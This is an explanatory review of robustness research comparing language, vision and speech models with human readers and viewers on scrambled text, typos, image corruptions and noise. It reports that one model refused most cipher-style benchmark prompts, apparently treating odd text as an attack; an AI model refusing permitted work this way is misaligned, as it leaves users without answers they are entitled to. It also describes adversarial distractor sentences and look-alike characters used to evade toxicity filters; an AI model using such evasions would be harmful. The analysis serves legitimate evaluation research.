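$$\frac{\text{accuracy on scrambled text} - \text{accuracy on random letters}}{\text{accuracy on clean text} - \text{accuracy on random letters}}$$

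GPT-4 scored 87.8% on this measure. If a model got 90% on clean text and 40% on random letters, a score of 87.8% would mean it got about 84% on scrambled text. The random-letter condition takes little compute to run, and it would make most robustness benchmarks easier to interpret.

On a set of algebra word problems, scrambling the whole question lowered GPT-4's score from 66.9% to 64.2% and that of its predecessor, GPT-3.5-turbo, from 52.8% to 29.9%. So in 2023 only the strongest model handled scrambled text well. A model with openly available weights, DeepSeek-Reasoner, has since caught up, with a score of 90.4%.

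*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) used 13 harder transformations of mathematics problems to test newer systems. One was the rail fence cipher, which writes letters in a zigzag across several rows and then reads off each row. With two rows, "muffins" becomes "mfisufn". On average, scores fell by 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Opus. All three companies have since released newer models.

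Claude refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols, and the benchmark counted each refusal as a failure, so its result is little evidence of how well it can read. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* attributes the refusals to safety training that leads the model to mistake odd-looking text for an attack. This may be right, but the refusals alone don't show what caused them. A refusal is still a failure for someone who wants an answer, but it needs a different fix from an inability to decode the text.

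### How the models recover the words

Zhuo and colleagues propose two mechanisms. The model may restate the problem in clean English in its written reasoning, or it may recover the words internally before it writes anything.

The researchers had Qwen3-30B sort its own responses by how well they restated the problem. When every word was shuffled, it labeled 47.7% of responses as restating the problem correctly and 52.0% as restating it with mistakes. The final answer was right in 62.6% of the first group and 16.6% of the second.

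These labels look unreliable. Qwen3-30B solves 94.1% of clean problems, so it should solve about that share of the problems it has restated correctly. With typos in every word, it supposedly restated 16.2% of the problems correctly but solved only 3.3% of those. The most likely explanation is that it accepted restatements that had changed the problem.

A better test was to tell the model either to restate the problem or not to:

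| Words shuffled | No instruction | Told to restate | Told not to restate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 71.6% | 76.0% | 68.8% |
| 50% | 60.5% | 64.6% | 56.6% |
| 70% | 51.3% | 51.8% | 43.1% |
| 100% | 40.7% | 34.5% | 35.0% |

Restating raised accuracy by 7 to 9 points when some words were left unshuffled, but gave no gain when all of them were shuffled. On typos, it raised accuracy by one point at the lightest level and lowered it at the others. This is decent evidence that restating helps a model that can already read most of the text, but it doesn't explain how the model reads an anagram.

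When one invisible character followed each visible one, instructing the model to clean up the text raised accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%. But the instruction also included a hint that the text was full of meaningless invisible characters, and this hint may have helped as much as the cleanup.

Models write out restored words whole instead of assembling them letter by letter, which suggests that they recover the words internally. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that rotary position embedding, a common way of encoding where each token sits in the text, keeps the shuffled letters close enough together for the network to treat them as a group, but they did not test this by changing the position encoding. DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models all use some form of rotary embedding, so it can't explain the gap between DeepSeek-Reasoner's score of 90.4% on fully shuffled text and Llama-3.1-70B's 35.8%.

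Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, scrambled the inner letters of long words and fed them to three Llama models. At each layer, they compared the model's internal representation of the scrambled word with that of the intact word, using a similarity score that is 1 when the two point in the same direction. By the final layer, similarity reached almost 1 when a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled, but only about 0.5 when all of them were. Blanking out the rest of the sentence made almost no difference, and they conclude that models rebuild words from their letters and hardly use context.

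This supports the idea of internal recovery, but the conclusion about context is too strong because all the words had at least ten letters, and long words rarely share their letters with another word. Context matters for pairs such as "who" and "how", which the experiment left out. Llama models also process text from left to right, so the representation of a word can't reflect anything that comes after it, though the model could still use the later words when it writes its answer. Wang and colleagues measured similarity inside the network, not whether the model answered questions correctly.

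Training on damaged text is another possible source of the ability. Cao and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B further on Wikipedia text with some words scrambled. It then restored fully scrambled sentences better than Falcon-180B, a model about 14 times its size. Sperduti and Moreo trained small BERT models from scratch on Wikipedia text with every word's letters sorted alphabetically, and performance on standard language tasks fell less than they had expected. So models can learn to read scrambled words from exposure to them, but it is unknown whether DeepSeek-Reasoner learned this way.

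### Could the models be remembering the problems?

GSM8K has been public since 2021, so models may have been trained on its problems and answers. A model could then recognise a damaged problem from a few surviving clues and recall the answer without using the rest of the text.

Two papers give good reason to suspect some memorisation. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) checked four small models, including Qwen3-4B, for statistical signs that they had memorised the text of GSM8K. It found such signs in 21% to 78% of the problems, depending on the model, but none in a version with redefined arithmetic operators, which the models could not have seen. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) hid parts of questions from MMLU, another public benchmark. In one version of its test, DeepSeek-V3 reproduced the hidden text exactly 60.0% of the time and Qwen3-235B 57.8%. These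 figures probably overstate memorisation, because English is predictable enough that a model can sometimes guess missing words, and they concern a different benchmark.

Zhuo and colleagues' results happen to provide a check on whether DeepSeek-Reasoner recognises problems from memory. The shuffled and typo conditions leave the same clues intact: the digits, the one- and two-letter words and the length of every word. If the model were recognising problems from those clues alone, it should do about equally well in both. It scored 90.4% in one and 16.0% in the other, so those clues alone can account for at most about 16% of the problems. Memory could still help the model fill in the rest of a problem once it has decoded half of it.

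Hu and colleagues included two rebuilt versions of GSM8K. GSM-Symbolic puts new names and numbers into the old problems, and GSM1k is a newly written set in the same style. They base their argument that memorisation isn't the main issue on spoken versions of the questions, which lower scores by 9.0 points on GSM8K, 8.8 on GSM-Symbolic and 7.1 on GSM1k. Typing errors, averaged over the six kinds in their results, lower scores by 2.4, 1.8 and 0.9 points respectively. The loss on GSM1k is less than 40% of the loss on GSM8K for typing errors, against 79% for speech. Individual results vary by several points between runs, so the exact fraction means little, but HIVE's evidence that memorisation isn't the main issue is weaker for typing errors than for speech.

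In HIVE, Hu and colleagues ask whether damage lowers scores because it stops a model from recalling a memorised solution. Zhuo's results raise a different worry, that recall kept DeepSeek-Reasoner's score up despite the damage. If it did, damage should lower scores more on new problems, where there is nothing to recall. In HIVE it lowered them less. This is only weak evidence against that worry, because HIVE used light damage and small models and never shuffled whole words.

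Cao and colleagues provide the best evidence that models can read scrambled text they haven't seen before. They tested the 14 March 2023 version of GPT-4 on news questions from 17 March onwards, which it can't have memorised. But finding a golfer's name in one scrambled sentence is easier than solving a scrambled arithmetic problem.

Zhuo and colleagues did not run two simple experiments that would settle most of this. The first is to shuffle GSM1k, or a newer benchmark, and compare the scores with those on shuffled GSM8K. The second comes from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), which gives a model the first 60% of a problem and checks whether its continuation contains the right answer. A model that often succeeds has probably seen the problems before.

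### Nobody tested whether people can read the text

Zhuo and colleagues describe their shuffled text as "almost unreadable to humans", but they didn't test any people in the main experiments or the appendix. The readability ratings in their summary of the perturbations are their own judgement.

The judgement may be too pessimistic. The example begins "A bero tskea 2 tsolb of uelb frebi", which stands for "A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber". Most adults could probably work that out in a minute or two, helped by the intact "2" and "of", though that is too slow for the text to count as readable.

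Cao and colleagues also say that fully scrambled text is hard even for humans, and note that human ability was not their focus. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, assume that readers can tell what the writer meant despite the typos. They used a language model to check whether each spoken rewrite kept the meaning of the original question, but they didn't measure human reading either.

Without human results for comparison, these tests can rank models and show which kinds of damage hurt them most, but not whether a low score reflects a weakness in the model or text that people would struggle to read too. If patient adults solved 15% of the problems with typos in every word, DeepSeek-Reasoner's 16.0% would be close to human performance, but if they solved 80%, the same score would be a serious weakness.

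## People and models on the same corrupted images

Researchers have compared people and models more thoroughly on damaged images than on damaged text, partly because a person can recognise a picture in a fraction of a second. These comparisons can show whether a model fails on inputs that people find easy, which the tests on shuffled arithmetic problems could not.

### Laboratory tests in 2018 and 2021

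In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) tested people and three image networks in twelve laboratory experiments. Each experiment altered photographs in one way, such as adding noise, blurring or rotating them, at up to eight strengths. Participants saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of random noise, and then clicked on one of 16 categories, such as dog, chair or truck. Random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. Most of the experiments had only five or six participants, but each person judged many images, giving 82,880 answers in total.

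People and networks did about equally well on mild colour changes. People had a small lead on low-contrast images and a larger one on noise, blur and rotation. Under strong noise, the network ResNet-152 answered "bottle" for almost every picture, while people spread their answers fairly evenly over the categories.

People no longer outperformed a network once it had trained on the same type of damage, but the training didn't carry over to other types. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored no better than chance on uniform noise.

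By 2021 the gap in accuracy between people and models had mostly closed. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered images. The best models matched or beat people on most of the sets. The largest gains came from training on more images, up to 940 million for one group of models.

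The models still made different mistakes from people. The 2021 tests measured this with *error consistency*, which compares how often a person and a model are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Suppose a person and a model each recognise 80% of the pictures. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 76%, κ is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.25. A κ of 1 would mean that they fail on the same pictures. Models agreed closely with one another but much less with people. A model can therefore match people's average accuracy and still fail on pictures that its users find obvious.

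### The human threshold as a severity limit

Human results can also determine how severe a test should be. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, proposed a rule for safety-critical vision software, such as that in self-driving cars. If damage to an image doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the software's either. The rule sets no requirement for images so damaged that people start to fail.

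Applying the rule requires a measure of damage that doesn't depend on software settings, because the same increase in brightness can reveal an object in a dark photograph and wash it out in a bright one. Hu and colleagues used Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), a formula that compares a damaged image with its original and estimates how much of the visual information a viewer could still extract. They defined visual change as 1 − VIF, so 0 means no loss and 1 means none of the information is left. Changes that are invisible or improve the image count as 0.

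The researchers then showed about 2,000 people photographs online, each for 200 milliseconds, and asked whether each one contained a car. For each type of damage, they sorted the answers by how much the photograph had visually changed, then used a statistical test to find the amount of change at which accuracy fell significantly below accuracy on the originals.

| Type of damage | Threshold, ImageNet photographs | Threshold, CIFAR-10 images |
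|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | not tested |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | not tested |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Shift in red, green and blue | 0.82 | not tested |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | not tested |

The main text gives 0.80 for brightness on ImageNet, so that threshold needs checking. CIFAR-10 thresholds are probably lower because the images are tiny and look blurry even before corruption. A designer would therefore have to measure thresholds again for each kind of image. The thresholds are also probably too lenient for harder tasks, since a vague outline may be enough to recognize a car but not to tell a wolf from a husky.

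A model meets the requirement if its accuracy on images up to the threshold is at least as high as on clean images. None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met it with 95% confidence, but a model can fail without a large drop in accuracy. Under Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 99.53% to 99.08%, a drop of 0.45 points with an estimated standard deviation of 0.61. It failed because meeting the requirement takes strong evidence that accuracy did not fall. Under the requirement's assumptions, a model with no true drop would fail about 95% of the time.

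For people, by contrast, damage counted as harmless until the test detected a drop in their performance. A smaller human study is less likely to detect a drop, so it would tend to set a higher threshold, which is harder for the model to meet. A fairer rule would set the same tolerance for both, for example a loss of no more than 2 points. Some of the failures on CIFAR-10 are more convincing, with losses of up to 8 points when the contrast changed.

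### Accuracy over the whole range of damage

Several of the same researchers later measured people's accuracy over the whole scale instead of stopping at a threshold. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen and colleagues recruited 7,718 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. They gave about 70,000 answers on images with 14 types of corruption and another 50,000 on the originals.

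To produce the test images for models, Shen and colleagues chose corruption settings at random and calculated the visual change in each image. They sorted the images into 40 narrow bands by the amount of change, found the accuracy in each band, and fitted a smooth severity curve that could only fall as damage increased. The curve's horizontal axis is lost visual information, and the area under it is the average accuracy over the whole scale, with equal weight for every amount of visual change.

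They also calculated how much of this scale ImageNet-C's five fixed levels cover, counting a band as covered if it held at least 20 images.

| Corruption | Scale covered by ImageNet-C | Scale covered by Shen and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 59.0% | 100% |
| Gaussian blur | 56.4% | 97.4% |
| Defocus blur | 53.8% | 92.3% |
| Shot noise | 46.2% | 59.0% |
| Frost | 43.6% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 43.6% | 87.2% |
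| Impulse noise | 38.5% | 64.1% |
| Motion blur | 33.3% | 97.4% |
| Glass blur | 33.3% | 94.9% |

ImageNet-C misses both light and heavy damage. It has almost no images with Gaussian noise below 0.5 on the scale, and none with defocus blur below 0.2 or above 0.8. In the car experiment, people's accuracy held up under defocus blur until 0.98, so for this corruption at least, ImageNet-C stops well short of the point where people fail at an easy task. For brightness, however, Hu and colleagues found that ImageNet-C goes beyond the range that people tolerate.

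Including the missing range can change which model looks better. Two versions of the NoisyMix network scored almost the same under ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, but the newer version was more accurate over the full range. In another pair of networks, the one with the higher ImageNet-C score was less accurate over the full range.

None of the 21 models that Shen and colleagues tested matched people over the whole range of Gaussian noise. The top three did better than people only at severities above about 0.85. There, they recognised objects that people missed, so some images that people can't recognise at a glance still contain enough information to identify the object.

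The crossover point is approximate. The human answers work out at about 5,000 per corruption, or 125 per band if they were evenly spread. With that many answers, the margin of error for a single band is about 9 points in either direction when accuracy is near 50%. Fitting a smooth curve reduces this error, but the models' lead over people was mostly small.

### Two indices and a worked example

An average over the whole scale can hide a crossover, so Shen and colleagues report two indices. Let h(v) be people's accuracy at visual change v, and m(v) the model's. The *Human-Relative Model Robustness Index* (HMRI) measures how much of people's performance the model reproduces:

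$$\text{HMRI} = 1 - \frac{\int_0^1 \max(0,\; h(v) - m(v))\,dv}{\int_0^1 h(v)\,dv}$$

The top of the fraction counts only the places where people are ahead. An HMRI of 1 means that the model is at least as accurate as people everywhere on the scale. The *Model Robustness Superiority Index* (MRSI) counts only the places where the model is ahead:

$$\text{MRSI} = \frac{\int_0^1 \max(0,\; m(v) - h(v))\,dv}{\int_0^1 m(v)\,dv}$$

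An MRSI of 0 means that the model never beats people. Here are invented accuracies for five equally wide bands:

| Visual change | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95% | 95% | 90% | 75% | 30% | 77.0% |
| Model | 90% | 88% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 71.6% |
| People's lead, in points | 5 | 7 | 10 | 15 | −10 | 5.4 |

People lead by 5, 7, 10 and 15 points in the first four bands. These leads add up to 37 points, an average of 7.4 over all five bands, so the HMRI is 1 − 7.4/77.0, or about 0.904. The model leads by 10 points in the last band, an average of 2 over all five, so the MRSI is 2/71.6, or about 0.028.

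The size of the gap, and even whether people or the model leads, depends heavily on which bands the benchmark includes. People lead by 5.4 points overall, by 9.3 points on the four lightest bands, and by only 2.5 points on the two heaviest. On the heaviest band alone, the model leads by 10 points.

Human scores can also be calculated from the published indices, because when the MRSI is 0, the HMRI is the model's average accuracy divided by people's. On median blur, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, a standard ResNet-50 averaged 53.2%, with an HMRI of 0.635 and an MRSI of 0, so people must have averaged about 84%. After Shen and colleagues trained the network further on about 12,000 images that included this kind of blur, its average rose to 69.4%, which closed about half the gap. As in the 2018 experiments, much of the network's weakness was therefore due to unfamiliarity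 with the damage.

### Whether to keep the hardest level

Shen and colleagues want benchmarks to cover the full range of visual change, while *SwordBench* leaves out ImageNet-C's level 5 as too heavily damaged. It supports this choice with example pictures and CLIP's results, but cites no human test. The accuracy of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, dropped the most at level 5.

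Leaving out some usable images does little harm in *SwordBench*, which compares editing methods, but it would do more harm in a robustness benchmark. People may easily recognize images with defocus blur at level 5 but find another corruption at the same level nearly impossible. A rule that removes both would discard good evidence about defocus blur.

Covering the full range of visual change still doesn't settle how much each part should count. Shen and colleagues weight all amounts equally, and they note that a system for the Arctic might need more weight on heavy snow. For uniform noise, human accuracy starts to fall at around 0.8, so people recognise images across about four-fifths of the scale almost as well as clean ones. Equal weighting therefore favours people in the average.

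This weighting may help explain why Shen and colleagues found a larger human lead than the 2021 laboratory tests did. Inattentive online participants are a less likely explanation, since they would lower the human scores and so shrink the lead. A curve of accuracy against severity avoids the choice of weights, and it is more useful if it shows people's accuracy beside the model's. Readers can then ignore the range where people fail if they care about ordinary use, or study it if they want to know what models can recover.

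### Two hundred milliseconds and other test conditions

Geirhos and colleagues limited viewing to 200 milliseconds to make the comparison fair to the networks, which processed each image in a single pass. With more time, the human visual system can send information from later stages of processing back to earlier ones. They showed a noise pattern after each photograph to minimise this feedback.

That limit suits research on how vision works, but it is less suitable for predicting failures in real use. Someone who asks a model to read a blurry receipt can look at it for as long as they like. With more time, people would probably recognise more of the heavily damaged images, so they might stay ahead of the models beyond 0.85. The 200-millisecond scores are a good measure of whether a picture is readable at a glance, but they don't measure how much a person could recover with unlimited time.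 The argument about fairness is also weaker for newer models that reason at length before answering.

The perceptual scale relies on VIF, which works for changes such as blur and noise but not for geometric changes such as rotation. Equal scores also don't mean equal difficulty. In the car experiment, colour jitter began to affect people at a score of 0.48, while defocus blur didn't affect them until 0.98. A designer who excluded every image scoring above 0.8 would keep some that people struggle with and discard others that they find easy. People's accuracy is a better basis for matching severities across corruptions.

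Collecting human data for every corruption can take a long time, but some of the data may be reusable. Shen and colleagues found that people's severity curves were statistically indistinguishable among four types of noise, and among five types of blur. They suggest checking whether people can tell a new corruption from one already tested. If people can't, the test designer can reuse the existing human scores, which would cut the time for a new corruption from about five and a half hours to five minutes. Models still need to be tested on each corruption, because noise types that look alike to people can affect models differently.

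### Who chooses the images

The way researchers select images can also create a gap between people and models. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses an experiment by Ullman and colleagues, who cropped photographs or lowered their resolution until more than half of people failed to recognise the object. Between the last recognisable version and the first unrecognisable one, the share of people who were right fell by 0.71. The drop for computer vision algorithms on the same images was only 0.14, which seemed to show that people rely on precise details that machines ignore. But when another experiment used images selected by a machine, the network had a moderately large drop and people had a small one.

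Stopping a benchmark at the human threshold is a similar kind of selection, because it keeps the range where people do well and removes the range where models might overtake them. This is reasonable for Hu and colleagues' safety rule, which is used to check whether software fails where people wouldn't, but it would bias a comparison of how well people and models see.

Li and colleagues made nearly the opposite choice in LAION-C, deliberately including images that challenge human perception. They tested 58 vision models and, on a smaller sample, two models that handle both pictures and text, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The best models matched or beat the best human participants. The participants had 2.5 seconds per image instead of 200 milliseconds, so short viewing times can't fully explain why models match people. But the result applies to unusual distortions such as mosaics,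 so it doesn't show that models outperform people on ordinary blur.

LAION-C was difficult for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but both models are now several generations old. The newest networks in Shen and colleagues' study date from 2023, and its only model trained on both images and text was a small version of CLIP. These studies are therefore better evidence about how to compare models with people than about how large the gap is for current models.

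*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) tests newer vision-language models but sets the severity by each model's own limit. It combines blur, noise, JPEG compression and lower resolution in increasing amounts, and keeps the first version of each picture that the model no longer recognises, to distinguish errors caused by poor images from errors caused by missing knowledge. Each model therefore gets different images, so the results are unsuitable for ranking models by robustness. But researchers could show people the same images. If most people still recognised the objects, this would show that the model fails too early, without the need for a perceptual scale.

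## People reading and hearing corrupted language

Psychologists were measuring how people read damaged text long before anyone tested language models on it. Most of their experiments recorded reading speed, whereas robustness benchmarks count wrong answers. Reading speeds help show which kinds of damage leave text readable, but comparing people with models also requires people's answers, which some studies of language software have collected.

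### What jumbled letters cost a reader

In the early 2000s, a message widely shared online claimed that research at Cambridge University had found jumbled words easy to read. Nobody at Cambridge had done such research. A member of Cambridge's MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, which studies how the brain processes language, wrote a page to correct the claim. *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres* (Rayner, White and colleagues, 2006) tested whether jumbled words are easy to read.

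Researchers tracked the eye movements of 30 Durham University students as they read 80 sentences. In the damaged sentences, two neighbouring letters were swapped in every content word (such as a noun or verb) of more than four letters. These words made up about 40% of all words.

| Letters swapped | Example | Words per minute | Drop in speed | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | could, solve, problem | 255 | – | – |
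| Inside the word | cuold, slove, probelm | 227 | 11% | 12% |
| At the end | coudl, sloev, problme | 189 | 26% | 35% |
| At the beginning | oculd, oslve, rpoblem | 163 | 36% | 56% |

The manuscript prints the first drop as 12%, but 227 is 11% below 255, and the Cambridge page also gives 11%.

The online message was therefore half right. Swaps inside a word had little effect, and according to the Cambridge page, people often don't notice them. But every kind of swap slowed readers down, and swaps at the beginning slowed them a lot. The students answered comprehension questions accurately, although half of them reported not understanding a few words.

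Rayner and colleagues consider these slowdowns underestimates, because more than half of the words were intact. If the slowdown grew in proportion to the number of damaged words, swapping the first letters in every word would slow people to about 106 words a minute, less than half their normal speed. This is a rough guess, since the damaged words were longer than average.

Even that would be much milder than a full shuffle. "Rpoblem" has two letters out of place, while "eltvew" has all six letters of "twelve" out of place. The experiment supports calling text with inner swaps readable, but it can't show how well people would answer Maria's question with the letters of every word shuffled.

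The participants were also university students, while many users of a homework website would be children. Pagán, Blythe and Liversedge, who studied how children read sentences with swapped letters, note that adults slow down most when a word's first letters are swapped, but that the effect of children's reading ability was less clear.

### Replaced and missing letters

Replacing letters does much more harm than moving them. Rayner and colleagues summarise an experiment from 1975, by Rayner and Kaiser, that measured how much longer people took to read text with one or two wrong letters in a word:

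| Position of the wrong letters | Wrong letters look similar | Wrong letters look different |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the word | pncblem: 2 times as long | prkylem: 3 times |
| At the end | problnc: 2 times | problky: 3 times |
| At the beginning | qroblem: 2.5 times | fyoblem: 4 times |

Replacing letters lowered comprehension in every case except when the new letters looked similar and were inside the word. When letters were swapped, readers always took less than 1.6 times as long as they did with normal text. Language models also struggle more with replaced letters. In the HIVE tests, replacing letters lowered accuracy about ten times as much as swapping or doubling them. People and models process text very differently, but both depend on having the right letters, so a severity scale that counts a swap and a replacement as one edit each will be misleading for both.

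*Parts, Wholes, and Context in Reading* tested how much guessing from the rest of the sentence helps people read damaged words. The experimenters showed 11 participants words from a murder mystery, one at a time, and adjusted the speed until each person read 80% of them correctly. They could also remove the cues from individual letters, from whole words or from the sentence, separately or together.

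With all cues available, people read 401 words a minute on average. Removing the sentence cues reduced this to 291, removing the whole-word cues to 339, and removing the letter cues to 135. Context therefore helps people read faster, but it compensates poorly for the loss of letter cues.

Damage also widened the differences between people. The fastest reader was about 1.9 times as fast as the slowest on intact text, 3.4 times as fast without letter cues, and 7 times as fast with all three kinds of cue removed (110 words a minute against 15). A baseline from a handful of people could therefore be very inaccurate at high severities even if it is accurate on clean text.

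One kind of damage to text can also make another more harmful. In *Reading without spaces*, people read sentences aloud more slowly and with more mistakes when some words had swapped letters, and the swaps did more harm when there were no spaces between the words. People with better vocabulary and spelling read faster and more accurately, but only when the spaces were missing. A designer who combines two perturbations should therefore measure their joint effect on people instead of estimating it from their separate effects.

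Missing letters are a harder case because the reader has to supply them. Eckler (1982), in *Compression of English Text*, discusses an experiment cited by Shannon in which six people restored, on average, 93% of a text with half of it deleted. The text was "FCTSSTRNGRHNFCTN", for "fact is stranger than fiction". Eckler objects that a familiar saying is easier to recognise than new text, and expects that deleting half of an ordinary passage would cause severe difficulties.

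The objection seems right, especially for arithmetic. If Maria's question lost its vowels, a person could probably restore ten of the eleven words but would still have to guess whether "nn" was "nine" or "none".

### Look-alike characters

People who want to get an insult past a filter often write it with look-alike characters, as in "!d10t". Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, imitated this with a program that replaces each character of a text with a chosen probability. They used three sets of replacements:

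- accents and similar marks, with one fixed replacement for each letter
- characters whose official description names the same letter, including some that look quite different from it
- characters whose images are similar, so that an "h" might become a "b"

Six university staff and students, all native or near-native speakers of English, tried to type out the original sentences. Even when the program replaced 80% of the characters, they got at least 93% of the characters right on average with every set.

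This is a strong result, but getting 93% of characters right doesn't mean getting 93% of questions right. Maria's question has 66 characters, counting spaces and punctuation, so someone who types "none" instead of "nine" gets 98.5% of the characters right but the answer wrong. Numbers were also the hardest part to restore in the image-based set, which was the only one that altered them. This makes sense, because a reader can infer one illegible letter of "workers" from the others, but can't infer an illegible 2 in "4,320 cars" from the rest of the phrase.

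Counting only perfectly copied sentences as readable would be too strict. People copied 72.5% of the clean sentences exactly, and the rest usually contained a misspelling or the wrong style of quotation mark. With accents added, they copied 75% exactly. Without the clean sentences for comparison, that figure would seem to show that accents make a quarter of sentences unreadable.

The people restored corrupted sentences, while the software did other tasks, such as labelling parts of speech and detecting toxic comments. With 40% of the characters replaced, all three programs that label parts of speech scored below 60% of their score on clean text. Because the tasks differ, we can't subtract one score from the other to get the size of the human advantage.

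It is fairer to compare which kind of damage was worst for people and which was worst for the software. People found accented text much easier to read than the second set of replacements, but the software's accuracy fell along almost the same curve for both. A person can see that "ê" is a kind of "e", whereas these programs received two character codes with no sign that they were related. When Eger and colleagues converted each odd character to the nearest standard look-alike before running the programs, performance on accented text returned almost to its level on clean text, so the programs had mostly lacked information about what the characters look like.

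These were small networks built for single tasks, so their scores are poor evidence about current language models. The test is still useful because its text is realistic input for at least toxicity filters. Replacing only 10% of characters lowered the software's toxicity rating for about a quarter of toxic comments. Filters will receive such text because people can read it, which is a good reason to test them on it even though nobody types that way by accident.

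### Distracting sentences

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, gave people and software the same questions from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which the answer is always a phrase from the paragraph. They left the paragraph's words intact and added a sentence at the end that resembled the question but didn't answer it. For the question "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?", the added sentence was about someone called Tadakatsu, who moved to Chicago in 1881.

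A program generated these sentences by changing names, numbers and other words in the question and inserting a made-up answer. Five online workers then independently corrected the grammar of each sentence, producing up to five versions, and three others removed any versions that were ungrammatical or contradicted the right answer.

The score is F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer. A perfect match scores 100. The middle figure for the software is an average calculated from the sixteen published scores.

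| | Original paragraph | One added sentence, chosen at random | Worst result from up to five versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |
| Average of sixteen systems | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |

People lost 13.1 points in the last column, but most of this loss could come from taking the worst of several results rather than from the added sentences fooling them. If people get 92.6% of answers right and three groups answer the same question independently, all three will be right only 0.926³, or 79.4%, of the time, even without an added sentence. The real groups' mistakes were probably not independent, and the number of versions varied, so the close match with people's actual score of 79.5 is partly luck. Jia and Liang make the same general point and recommend the middle column, where people lost 3.4 points and the software lost 28.8.

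Jia and Liang had three workers answer each question and scored the majority answer, or a random one if all three differed. A majority vote removes many individual mistakes, so one person working alone would probably have scored lower. Comparing the human score with that of a model that answers each question once therefore gives people an advantage.

Jia and Liang also tried adding ten-word strings of gibberish, chosen to confuse a particular system as much as possible. The average score of four systems fell from 75.7 to 6.7. They didn't test people on this version, because the procedure adjusts the string by querying the system thousands of times, which isn't possible with a person. They could still have shown people the strings that had fooled the systems. People would probably have ignored them, but there is no human score for the condition where the added text is least like ordinary writing.

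All sixteen systems predate today's large language models, so the 28.8-point loss is not an estimate of how current models would do. The human scores will stay relevant longer, and they show how much a baseline can change depending on how researchers collect and combine people's answers.

### Speech in noise

Matching severity is easier for sound than for text, because experimenters can play people and a speech recogniser exactly the same recording and measure the noise on a physical scale. The *signal-to-noise ratio* compares the power of the speech with the power of the noise, in decibels:

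$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10}\left(\frac{\text{power of speech}}{\text{power of noise}}\right)$$

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels, the speech and the noise are equally powerful. At 10 decibels the speech is ten times as powerful as the noise, and at −10 decibels it is a tenth as powerful.

Both listeners write down what they hear, so the same formula can score them. The *word error rate* is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words actually spoken. If the recording is "sold nine muffins" and the transcript is "sold fine muffins", one of the three words is wrong, so the rate is 33%.

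Repeating the test at several noise levels gives a severity curve for each listener, which shows the level at which they get half of the words right. Suppose people reach that point at a signal-to-noise ratio of −6 decibels and a recogniser at −2. The recogniser then needs a ratio 4 decibels higher, which means speech about 2.5 times as powerful in the same noise. This difference is easier to interpret than a gap in accuracy at one noise level, which could be near zero just because the recording was so clean that both got every word right, or so noisy that both got every word wrong.

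Different noises at the same decibel level can make speech harder to understand by different amounts. The hum of a fan is steady, while the chatter in a pub has brief gaps in which a listener can catch a syllable, but also words that a listener can mistake for the speaker's. Experimenters should therefore test each kind of noise separately. The number of replays allowed also matters, because readers can go back over a difficult word but listeners usually can't.

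### Giving people the shuffled problems

Text has no ready-made equivalent of the decibel, but experimenters can still match severity exactly by giving people the same damaged strings that the models received. The tests of language models on shuffled arithmetic problems didn't do this, so their scores have no human baseline. An experiment to supply one could use eight versions of each problem:

- the clean text
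- 30%, 70% or 100% of eligible words shuffled
- 30%, 70% or 100% of eligible words with four typo edits
- random letters in place of the real ones, as a check on guessing

Half of the participants would have a time limit and half would not, for a total of 16 conditions. A sensible limit might be twice the time a typical person needs for the clean version, which would keep the timed group close to the definition of readable. Both groups could use pencil and paper but no dictionary or software.

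Each person should see each problem only once, since anyone who has solved the clean version already knows the answer to the shuffled one. The experimenter can rotate the versions between people so that every problem still appears in all eight. The clean version is essential because adults make arithmetic mistakes too. If people solve 85% of clean problems and 80% of shuffled ones, shuffling has lowered their score by 5 points, and the other 15 points they lost are unrelated to reading.

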